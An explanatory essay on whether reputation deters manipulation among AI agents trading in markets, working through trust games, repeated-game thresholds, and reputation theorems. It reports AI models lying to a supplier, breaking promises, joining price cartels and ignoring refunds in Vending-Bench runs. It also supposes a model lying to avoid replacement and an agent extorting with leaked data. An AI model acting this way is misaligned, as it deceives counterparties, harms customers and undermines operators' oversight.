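# Whether reputation can deter manipulation among long-lived AI agents

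## Repeated dealings, reputation and manipulation

In game theory, an agent's reputation is what others believe about it, given its past behaviour. Protecting that reputation is a familiar reason to behave honestly. In *Reputations in Repeated Games*, Mailath and Samuelson (2013) write that people are sceptical of a watch offered by a stranger on a subway platform, but more confident of a special deal from an established jeweller. The jeweller could lose future customers by cheating. Since the early 1980s, economists have worked out when such a loss is large enough to keep a trader honest.

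The same question now arises for AI agents, programs that use language models to act for people over many steps. Some already trade with each other. In the AI company Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. Agents running on the company's model Claude then pitched, haggled and struck deals with one another to find each person something to read.

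*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* describes a simulated market in which a seller agent can list a product as high quality and then ship either that product or a cheaper one. The buyer agent has to decide whether to buy before it knows which it will get.

In this 2026 simulation, buyers rate each purchase thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a seller with a higher rating may attract more buyers. A seller that cheats therefore gains on one sale but may lose on later ones.

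### A single sale

The seller's temptation can be modeled as a small game. The seller chooses whether to deliver high or low quality, and the buyer chooses whether to trust the seller. A buyer who trusts the seller pays for the premium version of the product, and one who doesn't buys the basic version, so a sale takes place either way. In each cell, the first number is the seller's payoff and the second is the buyer's.

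| | Buyer trusts | Buyer does not trust |
|---|---|---|
| Seller delivers high quality | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Seller delivers low quality | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers come from Mailath and Samuelson's example, in which a firm chooses how much effort to put in and a customer chooses between a customised and a standardised product.

The seller earns more from low quality whatever the buyer does. It earns 3 instead of 2 if the buyer trusts it, and 1 instead of 0 if the buyer does not. If the buyer puts probability p on high quality, it earns 3p on average by trusting and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p by not trusting. Trusting is therefore at least as good as not trusting only if p is at least 1/2. But a buyer that knows the seller's payoffs can predict low quality, so it does not trust the seller, and each side earns 1.

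This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Both would prefer high quality and trust, which would give the seller 2 and the buyer 3. The seller cannot win the buyer's trust with a promise, because a seller that planned to cheat would make the same promise. Being free to cheat therefore leaves the seller worse off too. If it could bind itself to high quality before the buyer decided, the buyer would trust it and the seller would earn 2 instead of 1.

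### Many sales

Now suppose the seller stays in business and meets a new buyer in every round, and each buyer can see what the seller delivered in all earlier rounds. Game theorists call this a repeated game. The seller is a long-run player, whose reputation is at stake. Each buyer is a short-run player, which buys once and cares only about that purchase.

The seller's discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that it puts on the next round's payoff relative to the present one's. It accounts for the chance that there won't be a next round. An agent that values future income as highly as present income, but faces a 10% chance after each round that its operator will retire it, has a δ of 0.9. A payoff of 1 in every round from now on is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), or 10 when δ is 0.9.

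Suppose that buyers follow a simple rule. They trust the seller as long as its record shows nothing but high quality, and after one low-quality delivery no buyer ever trusts it again. An honest seller earns 2 in every round. A seller that cheats earns 3 once and then 1 in every later round, since low quality is its best choice once trust has gone. Honesty is at least as good if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

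Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so the condition is δ ≥ 1/2. In *Repeated Games*, Ray (2006) uses the same three payoffs for a cheater and derives the same threshold for the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does.

With a δ of 0.9, honesty is worth 20 and cheating is worth 12. With a δ of 0.4, honesty is worth about 3.33 and cheating about 3.67, so the seller cheats. The threshold is 1/2 because a seller who cheats gains 1 now but loses 1 in every later round, and the discounted losses total at least 1 only when δ is 1/2 or more.

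The buyers' threat must also be believable, and it is, because carrying it out requires no sacrifice. Once everyone expects low quality, a buyer does best by not trusting, and a seller that expects no trust does best by delivering low quality. The punishment is also as harsh as possible, since the seller can always secure 1 by delivering low quality, so no other rule could keep a seller with a δ below 1/2 honest in every round. More forgiving rules require a more patient seller. If buyers withheld trust for only two rounds, the seller would need δ + δ² ≥ 1, which means a δ of at least about 0.62. The seller would also need a higher δ if buyers sometimes failed to detect a low-quality delivery.

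Reputation no longer deters cheating when everyone can foresee the last round. Suppose the seller will make exactly 100 sales. In round 100 it has no future sales to protect, so it delivers low quality, and the buyer, expecting this, does not trust it. Conduct in round 99 then cannot affect round 100, so the seller cheats in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. When all motives are known, the only equilibrium consistent with this reasoning is low quality and no trust in every round.

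### Too many equilibria

Honesty sustained by the threat of lost trust is an example of a general result called the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a standard version in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Any combination of payoffs can arise in an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game if the players are patient enough, provided that the single-round game allows that combination and each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. With more than two players, the theorem also needs a technical condition that ensures players can punish one without punishing all the rest.

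That version assumes that every player stays in the game. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, studied games in which some players deal only once. A short-run player always picks what is best for it in the current round, which rules out some kinds of cooperation. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, where both players move at once, the short-run player in each round cheats, so the long-run player cheats too. The seller and its buyers avoid this problem because a buyer that expects high quality gains by trusting the seller.

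Mailath and Samuelson report that a patient seller can earn any average payoff from 1 to 2 in equilibrium. A buyer trusts the seller only if high quality is reasonably likely, so delivering high quality must be among the seller's best choices in every round in which it has trust. A seller that always made that choice would earn at most 2 a round, so no equilibrium can give it more. If buyers could check the odds of getting high quality, the seller could deliver low quality just under half the time, leave buyers barely willing to trust it, and earn nearly 2.5 a round, but buyers see only the quality they receive.

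Endless mistrust is at the bottom of the range, where the seller always delivers low quality and no buyer ever trusts it. This is an equilibrium for every value of δ, even those very close to 1, because neither side can gain by changing course alone. A δ of at least 1/2 therefore makes honesty possible but not certain. Ray makes the same point about price-fixing among firms, arguing that the theory doesn't justify assuming the best of the many equilibria will occur.

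### Two meanings of "reputation"

In the game so far, everyone knows the seller's motives. Many economists still say that an honest seller "has a good reputation" and that a cheat "loses" it. Mailath and Samuelson call this the interpretive approach, because the word "reputation" only describes an equilibrium and adds nothing to the analysis. Buyers stop trusting a cheat because that is the pattern everyone expects, without having learned anything new about the seller. Under this approach, buyers also have no reason to think high quality more likely now than at the start, however many times the seller has delivered it, though most people would assume that they do.

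In the other approach, buyers use the seller's record to infer its type, a hidden and lasting feature that fixes its preferences or behaviour. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (Li and Pei, 2021) uses a simple version with two types. A commitment type plays the same action in every round whatever the incentives, so a seller of this type always delivers high quality. A strategic type chooses whatever benefits it most over time, which may include imitating the commitment type. The seller's reputation is the probability that buyers, after reading the record, assign to it being the commitment type.

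For instance, suppose buyers begin with a 10% belief that the seller is committed to honesty and expect a strategic seller to deliver high quality a third of the time. They then expect high quality with a probability of 40%, too low to make trusting the seller worthwhile. By Bayes' rule, one high-quality delivery raises their belief in the commitment type to 25% and the expected chance of high quality next time to 50%, which is just enough. One low-quality delivery would have cut their belief in the commitment type to zero, since that type never delivers low quality.

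Here buyers can learn about the seller's motives from its record, whereas they had nothing to learn when all motives were known. Even a small chance that the seller is a committed type also guarantees a sufficiently patient seller a payoff close to 2, which rules out equilibria where buyers never trust it.

### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation means getting a counterpart to act against its own interest through false statements, broken promises or a misleading record. For example, a seller manipulates a trusting buyer by promising high quality and shipping low quality, which leaves the buyer with 0 instead of the 1 it would have got by not trusting. Selling low quality to a buyer that expects it is not manipulation, because nobody has misled the buyer.

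Recent tests of AI agents provide less clear-cut cases. Andon Labs, which tests how AI models run businesses, has a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model gets $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and its supplier refused to lower the price. Claude then manipulated a competing supplier by falsely claiming to pay $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol sold stock that it had promised to pull.

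Hard bargaining differs from manipulation because it puts pressure on a counterpart without misleading it about the facts. For example, an agent might ask for a very low price, or threaten to buy elsewhere and mean it. Andon Labs likewise treats asking for a low price as normal negotiation and citing an invented price history as lying.

Honest errors are harder to separate from lies, since models often misremember figures. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) measures falsehood without considering intent. In its simulated market, a seller agent sees only some of its product's true attributes and writes its own listing. An attribute that the seller adds counts as a fabrication only if the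 product lacks it. The measure is the share of added claims that are false, whether they were careless guesses or deliberate lies.

A reputation system usually has the same limitation. Buyers can see that a product fell short of its description, but they rarely see the seller's reasoning. An honest seller may therefore lose trust for making mistakes, and a dishonest one may pass off deception as a mistake.

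Some harmful conduct falls outside the definition of manipulation. Andon Labs found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against rival agents. A cartel can hurt customers without telling them anything false. Rivals who join may be glad to have an honest partner, so a good reputation among them would make the harm to customers worse.

### The deterrence argument

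The argument for relying on reputation is that manipulation leaves evidence in a record, others who read the record trust the agent less, and the agent then loses more in future business than it gained by manipulating. An agent that looks ahead would therefore stay honest, even if it cared only about its own payoff.

Some evidence suggests that agents do weigh penalties. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring customers' refund emails would save money and tokens, the units of text that a model processes, because there was no clear penalty. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, the model paid customers $8.54 across six runs. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in the same test and still won. Penalties are evidently not the only influence on conduct, and agents may differ in ways that a counterpart would want to learn about.

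The argument depends on six premises:

1. Some agents might be committed to honesty. Buyers need to give this at least a small probability. Without it, honesty is still possible when δ is at least 1/2, but so is endless mistrust.
2. The reputation worth having is one for honesty. This holds for the seller, because buyers trust it only if they expect high quality. It need not hold elsewhere: an established firm may gain more from being known to fight any company that enters its market.
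3. Observers learn fast enough. If buyers are slow to notice low quality, or cannot tell it from bad luck, the seller can go on cheating people who still trust its old record.
4. The future outweighs the gain from cheating. In the basic game this means a δ of at least 1/2, but a larger one-time gain or a smaller later loss raises the threshold. An agent near the end of its operating life has little future trade to protect.
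5. The record stays attached to the agent. A seller that can return under a new name escapes the 1 a round that was supposed to punish it. Copies and updates of an AI model also make it unclear whose conduct an old record describes.
6. Agents that learn from experience respond as the theory assumes. The seller in the model calculates the value of its whole future, and the buyers revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. Agents whose behaviour comes from training may do neither, and may need to lose trust many times before they stop cheating, if they stop at all.

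## What a small chance of an honest type guarantees

The deterrence argument assumes that some agents might be committed to honesty. In the early 1980s, economists studying price wars worked out how much even a small chance of a committed type can change.

### The chain-store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten imagined a chain store with branches in many towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain either starts a price war or shares the market, and every later rival sees which it chose. The payoffs below meet the conditions that *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) sets for this game.

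| | Chain | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 2 | 0 |
| Rival enters, chain shares the market | 0 | 1/2 |
| Rival enters, chain starts a price war | −1 | −1/2 |

A price war leaves the chain 1 worse off than sharing, so it makes sense only if it frightens off later rivals. No rivals come after the last one, so the chain shares the last market. Fighting the second-to-last rival therefore can't deter the last, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, as it did for the seller with exactly 100 sales. Every rival enters and the chain never fights, although with 1,000 towns it seems obvious that the chain should fight the first few.

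Selten called this a paradox because the conclusion is hard to believe. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, considers a chain that has fought all of the first 100 rivals. By the backward reasoning, rival 101 should still enter and expect no fight. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, attributed the paradox to common knowledge. Every rival knows that sharing is the chain's best response to entry, knows that all the others know it, and so on. Because the rivals are already certain of the chain's motives, they have nothing to learn from its record.

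Both 1982 papers removed that certainty. Kreps and Wilson supposed that rivals see a small chance that the chain is tough, meaning it gains from price wars. Milgrom and Roberts supposed that rivals see a small chance that the chain follows a simple rule, such as always fighting. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight, because sharing the market even once would reveal that it is ordinary, and every later rival would enter.

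In a long game, even a very small chance that the chain is tough can keep most rivals out. With the payoffs above, a rival enters only if it thinks the probability of a price war is at most 1/2. A tough chain always fights, so when a rival enters and the chain fights, the belief that the chain is tough at least doubles. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, a rival stays out if that belief is above (1/2)ⁿ, where n is the number of rivals left, including itself. Since (1/2)¹⁰ is 1/1,024, all but the last nine rivals stay out if they start with a belief of 1 in 1,000. In a game with 1,000 towns, that is 991 rivals.

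Near the end, the ordinary chain chooses at random whether to fight. If three rivals remain and they think there is a 10% chance that the chain is the tough type, an ordinary chain would fight a third of the time. A price war would then raise their estimate to 25%, just as one high-quality delivery did in the earlier example of buyers learning about a seller.

### A floor under the seller's payoff

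A weakness of the 1982 solutions was that their prediction depended on which rare type the theorist added. For example, adding a small chance that the chain always shares changes nothing. Fudenberg and Maskin showed in 1986 that a theorist free to choose the rare type can support almost any outcome that all players prefer to the single-round equilibrium.

In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) got round the problem by looking for a payoff that the long-run player can secure in every equilibrium, rather than solving for the equilibrium. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg payoff, the most a player could earn by committing to one action in advance when the others respond as best they can. For the seller, that action is high quality and the payoff is 2.

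If the short-run players give any positive probability to a type that always takes the Stackelberg action, the long-run player's payoff in every Nash equilibrium exceeds a bound that approaches the Stackelberg payoff as the long-run player's discount factor δ approaches 1.

The proof for the seller's case needs only Bayes' rule and some counting. Suppose buyers start out believing there is a 1% chance that the seller is the honest type, and consider what a strategic seller would earn by delivering high quality in every round.

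Let μ be the buyers' belief in the honest type at the start of a round, after a record of nothing but high quality. Let h be the total probability that they give to high quality in that round, including the chance that a strategic seller delivers it too. The honest type delivers high quality for certain, so Bayes' rule gives the belief after one more high-quality delivery as

μ′ = μ/h.

Since h is at most 1, the belief never falls while the record stays clean.

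Buyers trust the seller whenever h is above 1/2, so in any round where the buyer does not trust the seller, h must be 1/2 or less. Dividing by h therefore at least doubles the belief that the seller is the honest type. Starting from 1%, the belief after each such round is at least 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and then 64%. There cannot be a seventh such round, because buyers who are at least 64% sure of the honest type expect high quality with at least that probability, and so trust the seller.

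The six untrusted rounds can come at any time, but the seller loses most if they all come at the start. It then earns 0 for six rounds and 2 in every later one. Multiplying a discounted total by (1 − δ) turns it into an average per round, which here is

(1 − δ)(2δ⁶ + 2δ⁷ + …) = 2δ⁶.

With a δ of 0.99, this comes to about 1.88. A strategic seller can always choose to behave this way, so no equilibrium can give it a lower payoff. Endless mistrust, which would give it only 1, is therefore no longer an equilibrium. As Mailath and Samuelson explain, a seller that kept delivering high quality would repeatedly surprise the buyers, and their belief that it is honest cannot jump upwards forever.

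Wolitzky proves the general theorem in the same way. If short-run players respond properly once they give the honest action a probability of at least q, the number of surprises is at most log μ₀/log q, where μ₀ is the probability they initially give to the honest type. In the running example q is 1/2, so halving μ₀ adds about one more round in which the seller isn't trusted.

| Initial belief in the honest type | Most untrusted rounds | Floor with δ = 0.9 | Floor with δ = 0.99 | Floor with δ = 0.999 |
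|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 1.46 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
| 1% | 6 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 0.77 | 1.83 | 1.98 |
| 1 in a million | 19 | 0.27 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

The initial belief hardly matters for a very patient seller, but it matters a great deal for a less patient one. Even with a belief of one in a million, the seller waits at most 19 rounds for trust, and with a δ of 0.99 it secures about 1.65. Because the seller can always earn 1 by delivering low quality, a guaranteed floor below 1 adds nothing. The floor rises above 1 only when δ is above about 0.89 with a 1% belief, or above about 0.96 with a one-in-a-million belief. A useful guarantee therefore requires much more patience than an honest equilibrium, which is possible from a δ of 1/2.

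The same count applies to the seller with exactly 100 sales. If buyers initially think there is a 1% chance that the seller is the honest type, they withhold trust in at most six rounds when it always delivers high quality. Without discounting, the seller then earns at least 188 in total, compared with 100 when everyone knew its motives.

The theorem also holds when buyers consider many other types possible, such as a seller that behaves well for 50 rounds and then starts cheating. The proof still works because h already includes the chance of high quality from every type. The players also don't need to reach an equilibrium. Wolitzky notes that it is enough for the buyers to respond well to some strategy of the seller, and for the seller to respond well to the buyers' behaviour. This matters for AI agents because nothing ensures that newly deployed agents will share the same expectations.

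### Why a high payoff need not mean honesty

A strategic seller can secure nearly 2 by always delivering high quality, but it may be able to earn as much another way. Li and Pei derived a formula for the smallest share of rounds in which a patient player can take the honest action in equilibrium. For the payoffs in the running example, that share is one third, counting early rounds more heavily.

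To see why, suppose that in some rounds buyers expect high quality with a probability of exactly 1/2 and decide to trust. The seller delivers high quality half the time in these rounds and earns 2.5 on average. In the remaining rounds it delivers low quality to buyers that don't trust it, and earns 1. Its overall average must be at least 2, because it could earn about that much by staying honest. If q is the share of trusting rounds, then

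2.5q + (1 − q) ≥ 2,

so q must be at least 2/3. The seller delivers high quality in half of those rounds, which is a third of all rounds. Li and Pei proved that equilibria arbitrarily close to this limit exist when the seller is patient enough.

In the limiting case, a buyer pays for the premium version and gets the basic one in a third of all rounds. If the seller promised high quality each time, it is manipulating buyers often, even though its reputation is working as the theorem predicts. Buyers earn about 1.33 a round on average, compared with 3 from an honest seller. The theorem therefore cannot show by itself that reputation deters manipulation. It shows that a patient seller would earn a lot by being honest, but the seller may earn just as much by behaving some other way.

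Buyers can narrow the gap by demanding better odds before they choose the premium product, and Li and Pei point out that a subsidy for the basic product makes them do this. In the running example, a subsidy of 1/2 would raise the buyers' threshold from 1/2 to 3/4. The seller would then have to deliver high quality in at least 60% of rounds, and the share of rounds in which it could cheat a trusting buyer would fall from a third to a fifth. But the seller might take longer to earn trust. Each untrusted delivery would now raise the belief by a factor of only 4/3, so with a 1% initial belief an honest seller might go without trust for 16 rounds instead of 6.

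A clean record can also leave buyers no better informed about the seller's type. In one equilibrium the strategic seller delivers high quality in every round, just as the honest type does. Then h is 1, so the belief in the honest type stays at 1% however long the record grows. Buyers are right to trust this seller only because they expect its incentives to last. If those incentives changed, for example because the seller was about to close, its record would give buyers almost no reason to expect honesty.

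### Buyers who see only part of the record

In the proof, each buyer sees everything the seller has delivered. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei 2020) studies buyers who see what all earlier buyers chose, but only a limited number of the seller's past deliveries. The floor then disappears, because however patient the seller is and however large that number, some equilibria leave the seller with no more than its worst single-round equilibrium payoff, which is 1 in the running example.

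In these equilibria, buyers start out mistrusting the seller. After a high-quality delivery, the next buyer trusts the seller with only a small probability, but once one buyer does, later buyers do too. A more patient seller will keep trying for longer, so the probability of winning trust can be even smaller and the wait can grow with the seller's patience. The longer wait then offsets the gains expected from patience. The model may help explain why consumers in some developing countries have continued to mistrust sellers of malaria drugs, fruit and milk powder, which the 1989 theorem would not predict.

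### When both sides are patient

The theorem also requires short-run buyers, who trust the seller as soon as they expect high quality, whatever its motives. An AI agent that buys from the same seller for years must also consider how the seller will react to its choices. It can't learn this from a long record of high quality if the record only covers how the seller behaves while the buyer follows its usual pattern.

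Mailath and Samuelson illustrate the danger with an example adapted from Schmidt (1992), *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*. In one version, two long-run players each earn 10 a round if both cooperate. If the second player exploits the first, the second earns 9 and the first loses 6. Exploitation is worse for both, yet in equilibrium the second player alternates between cooperating and exploiting, and earns 9.5 on average.

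The second player keeps alternating because it sees a 10% chance that the first player is a type that cooperates only while the alternation continues and permanently stops cooperating if it ends. Switching to full cooperation would give the second player 10 with a probability of 90% and at most 1 with a probability of 10%, or at most 9.1 on average. So it never switches, and never finds out that the first player is probably not that type. The first player earns 2 a round instead of 10, even though the second player also sees a 10% chance that the first player always cooperates.

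When both players are equally patient, reputation can fail even without such a vengeful type. Cripps and Thomas showed this in 1997 with a game in which both players have the same interests. Each player has a good option and a bad one, and each gets 1 if both choose the good option and 0 otherwise. The second player thinks there is a small chance that the first is committed to the good option. A short-run partner would choose the good option at once, since the bad option always yields 0. But with two patient players, the first player gets almost nothing in some equilibria.

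*Multiple Long-Run Players* (Pei 2023) describes such an equilibrium. For N rounds, the second player chooses the bad option. The strategic first player usually chooses the good one, but in each round it has a small chance of choosing the bad one, which reveals that it is not committed. If it does this while the second player is also choosing the bad option, both are partly rewarded later. If it does this when the second player has tried the good option, both earn nothing from then on. If it chooses the good option in all N rounds, the two players coordinate on the good option forever.

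The second player therefore risks all its future payoffs for a small immediate gain if it tries the good option early. The more patient it is, the smaller the chance of a lapse that is enough to deter it. But when lapses are rare, a round without one is weak evidence for the committed type, so belief in that type rises very slowly. With a δ of 0.99 and an initial belief of 1%, the inequality in Pei's proof allows 171 rounds of failed coordination, which would reduce the first player's average payoff from 1 to about 0.18.

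Chan (2000), in *On the Non-Existence of Reputation Effects in Two-Person Infinitely-Repeated Games*, found that the problem is widespread. If the players are equally patient, δ is close enough to 1 and the chance of a committed type is small enough, the player with the reputation can end up with any feasible payoff above the worst its opponent could force on it. The exceptions are games where the committed action is the player's best choice in a single round, whatever the other does, and games where the players' interests strictly conflict, so that the commitment gives one player its best outcome and the other its worst.

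The seller fits neither exception. High quality is never its best choice in a single round, and it gives a trusting buyer 3, more than the 1 the buyer can guarantee itself. If the seller is patient and the buyer is equally patient, the seller can therefore lose its guarantee of nearly 2 and may earn barely more than 1. An honest equilibrium still exists, but the theory doesn't rule out the others.

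The chain store does fit, because a commitment to price wars gives the chain its best outcome and keeps the rival at its worst. In *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests*, Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer (2005) proved that a patient player in such a game secures nearly its full commitment payoff, even against an equally patient opponent. A rival that already expects its worst outcome has no future rewards to lose, so no threat can stop it from giving in. A buyer that does well from an honest seller has a lot to lose, so it is easier to deter with threats. Between equally patient agents, these results therefore give a stronger guarantee for a reputation for toughness than for one for honesty.

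The failures are fragile. According to Wolitzky, reputation works again in Cripps and Thomas's game if one player is far more patient than the other, or if each sees the other's actions with some noise. Mailath and Samuelson explain that noise can help because mistakes and misreadings sometimes set off a hidden punishment, or fail to, so the players learn how their partners really respond.

Whether an AI buyer counts as short-run depends more on the relationship than on the buyer's lifespan. A buyer agent may operate for years but meet each seller only once. If nothing it does today will change how this seller treats it later, it only needs to consider whether high quality is likely, and the seller's floor holds. The failures are a risk in long one-to-one relationships, such as when a purchasing agent orders from the same supplier's agent every day.

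If both agents have reputations to build, they may also end up in a contest that harms both. Kreps and Wilson analysed a version of the chain-store game in which a single rival returns repeatedly and each side suspects that the other may be tough. The two then play a game of chicken. In each round, an ordinary chain or rival gives in with a small probability and otherwise keeps fighting, though both lose money while the fight lasts.

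### What could be the honest type among AI agents

An obvious candidate for the honest type is a model whose training makes it keep its promises even when breaking them would benefit it. Such a model resembles the firm in Milgrom and Roberts's account that follows a simple rule. It need not benefit from honesty, whereas Kreps and Wilson's tough chain profits from price wars. The difference has little effect on the mathematics because, as Mailath and Samuelson note, one can describe a type that always takes a certain action as one that earns 1 for taking it and 0 otherwise.

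They add a condition that a trained model might not meet. The committed action must be the type's best choice over the whole repeated game, not just in a single round. For example, a model might value honesty but tell one lie to stop its operator from replacing it with a less honest model. It fails the condition because it prefers honesty in any single round but lies for the sake of later ones. A model also fails if it keeps small promises but breaks large ones, or if it turns dishonest just before its operator shuts it down.

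By this standard, the models that lied to a supplier or broke a promise in the Vending-Bench runs were not committed to honesty, because the strict reputation model treats a single lapse as proof. Assuming that even an honest agent sometimes makes mistakes would be more realistic, but buyers would then have to judge a noisy record, and trust would take longer to build.

Under the theorem, a strategic seller gets its floor provided that buyers think a truly honest model might exist, even if none does. Buyers who have ruled out an honest model will never change their minds, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. Trust is then still possible, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

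Even weak evidence that a developer's training works could therefore be useful. Raising the probability buyers assign to an honest type from one in a million to 1% reduces the number of untrusted rounds by up to 13. With a δ of 0.99, this raises the floor from about 1.65 to 1.88. With a δ of 0.9, the floor rises from 0.27 to 1.06, which is still barely more than the seller could earn by cheating everyone.

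Ordinary software could play the same role. Suppose a program outside the model's control ships exactly what the listing describes. If buyers can inspect the program and confirm that it controls the shipments, the seller has bound itself in advance and earns 2 from the first round without needing a reputation. If they can't, they still have a reason to put some probability on the honest type, because such a program might control the shipments.

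Buyers that deal with unfamiliar models may suspect many other types, such as a model that is honest until the stakes are high or one that retaliates when a customer changes its habits. If the buyers are short-run, these suspicions don't lower the seller's guaranteed minimum payoff, as long as the probability of the honest type stays the same. In a long relationship they can do real harm. In Schmidt's example, a 10% suspicion of a retaliating partner was enough to sustain the bad outcome.

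## Which reputations are worth having

The theorem's guarantee holds whether or not the imitated type is honest. If buyers think a patient agent might be committed to some fixed way of behaving, the agent can earn nearly as much as that behaviour would bring if buyers expected it. A self-interested agent would therefore want whichever reputation earns it the most.

### Cheating just under half the time

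In the running example, suppose the seller could bind itself to deliver high quality with probability q, choosing at random in each round. If q is above 1/2, buyers trust it and it earns, on average,

2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q.

The seller earns 2 by always providing high quality, about 2.33 with a q of 2/3, and 2.49 with a q of 0.51. Its payoff approaches 2.5 as q falls toward 1/2, but no commitment guarantees that much. At exactly 1/2, buyers gain nothing by trusting the seller and may refuse, which would leave it with 0.5.

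The extra profit comes at the buyers' expense. They average 3 a round with an honest seller, 2 when q is 2/3, and barely more than 1.5 as q nears 1/2. At that point they would do almost as well by always choosing the basic version.

When everyone knows the seller's motives, no equilibrium gives it a payoff above 2. Mailath and Samuelson show that if buyers see some chance that the seller is a type that delivers high quality two-thirds of the time, a patient seller can secure nearly 2.33 by imitating that type. A single low-quality delivery no longer reveals the imitation, because the imitated type also delivers low quality sometimes.

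This reputation takes much longer to build because a seller with a q of 2/3 is hard to tell from one with a q of 1/2. On a logarithmic scale, each untrusted round provides at least 0.69 units (ln 2) of evidence for an honest type, but may provide only 0.057 on average for the two-thirds type. Buyers who start with a 1% belief in a type can receive at most 4.6 units before they are convinced. That allows at most 6 untrusted rounds for an honest seller and an average of up to 81 for one that cheats a third of the time.

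If δ is 0.99, imitating the two-thirds type therefore guarantees the seller only about 0.71, less than the seller could earn by cheating everyone. If δ is 0.999, imitating that type guarantees about 2.17, compared with 1.99 for honesty. Judged by these guarantees, imitating the two-thirds type beats honesty only if δ is above about 0.998.

Such a seller misleads nobody if its listing gives the true odds. If it promises high quality every time, it breaks its promise in a third of rounds, but buyers keep trusting it because the other two-thirds make buying worthwhile. More demanding buyers would reduce the seller's reward. For example, the subsidy that raises their threshold to 3/4 lowers the seller's limit from 2.5 to 2.25.

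### Reputations for toughness

The chain store wants a reputation for starting price wars, and that reputation works by keeping rivals at their worst outcome. Customers may get low prices during a price war, but they lose the competitor that would have kept prices down afterwards.

Subsidizing rivals can make the incumbent more aggressive. Li and Pei study a version in which the incumbent sets its prices at the same moment as a rival decides whether to enter. Suppose the rival gains 1/2 by entering against normal prices and loses 1/2 against low ones, and that low prices halve the incumbent's profit when no rival enters. Their formula implies that a patient incumbent sets low prices in at least a third of rounds. A subsidy of 0.4 to each entrant raises that minimum to 82%, because the incumbent must now be more aggressive to keep rivals out. If the subsidy exceeds 0.5, every rival enters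 whatever the incumbent does, so the incumbent stops setting low prices.

A reputation for carrying out threats is valuable for similar reasons. Suppose an agent threatens to publish a company's private data unless the company pays. Once the company has refused, publishing the data earns the agent nothing, but it makes the next company more likely to pay. The agent may never say anything false, so this is coercion rather than manipulation, and its truthfulness makes the threat more effective.

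Members of a price cartel also need to trust one another. Suppose two sellers each earn 2 a round while both keep prices high. A seller that undercuts the other earns 3 once, and both earn 1 a round after that. These payoffs are the same as the honest seller's, so the cartel can also last if δ is at least 1/2. The longer horizons and clearer records that help buyers keep a seller honest can therefore also help sellers overcharge buyers.

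A reputation that customers like can harm other people. A vehicle inspector known for passing cars that pollute too much may attract drivers, but everyone else has to breathe the exhaust. A high rating from the parties an agent deals with shows only that the agent served them well.

### The honest mechanic

In the running example, a buyer that distrusts the seller still buys the basic version, so the seller can keep adding good deliveries to its record. Mailath and Samuelson also describe a game in which a distrustful customer buys nothing, which leaves later customers with nothing to learn from. This game has an equilibrium in which nobody ever buys, even if customers see a small chance that the seller is honest.

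Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, found that concern for reputation can even rule out the good outcome. In their model, a mechanic serves a new motorist in each round. Each car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Later motorists see which repair she made but not which one the car needed.

The model requires only that a wrong repair hurts more than the right one helps. Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the motorist, a wrong one is worth −2, and both sides get 0 if the motorist goes elsewhere. The mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist, so she has no reason to overcharge. If motorists know this, there is an equilibrium in which they always hire her and she always makes the right repair.

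Suppose motorists see a small chance that the mechanic is a crook who replaces every engine. Hiring a crook gives a motorist an average payoff of −0.5. If an ordinary mechanic always makes the right repair, hiring is worthwhile only when the probability that the mechanic is a crook is at most 2/3.

An ordinary mechanic who is always honest replaces half the engines and a crook replaces all of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that she is a crook. If customers initially put the probability that she is a crook at 10%, five honest replacements in a row would raise it to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and then 78%. At that point customers stop hiring her, and because they see no more of her work, she can't win back their trust.

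Consider an ordinary mechanic at 64% who sees a car that needs an engine. If she replaces it, she earns 1 now and nothing afterwards. If she does a tune-up instead, she loses 2 now, but proves that she isn't a crook. Assume, as Mailath and Samuelson do in their version, that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be ordinary. She then earns 1 in every later round, so the tune-up is worth

−2 + δ/(1 − δ).

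This is more than 1 if δ is above 3/4. With a δ of 0.9, the tune-up is worth 7.

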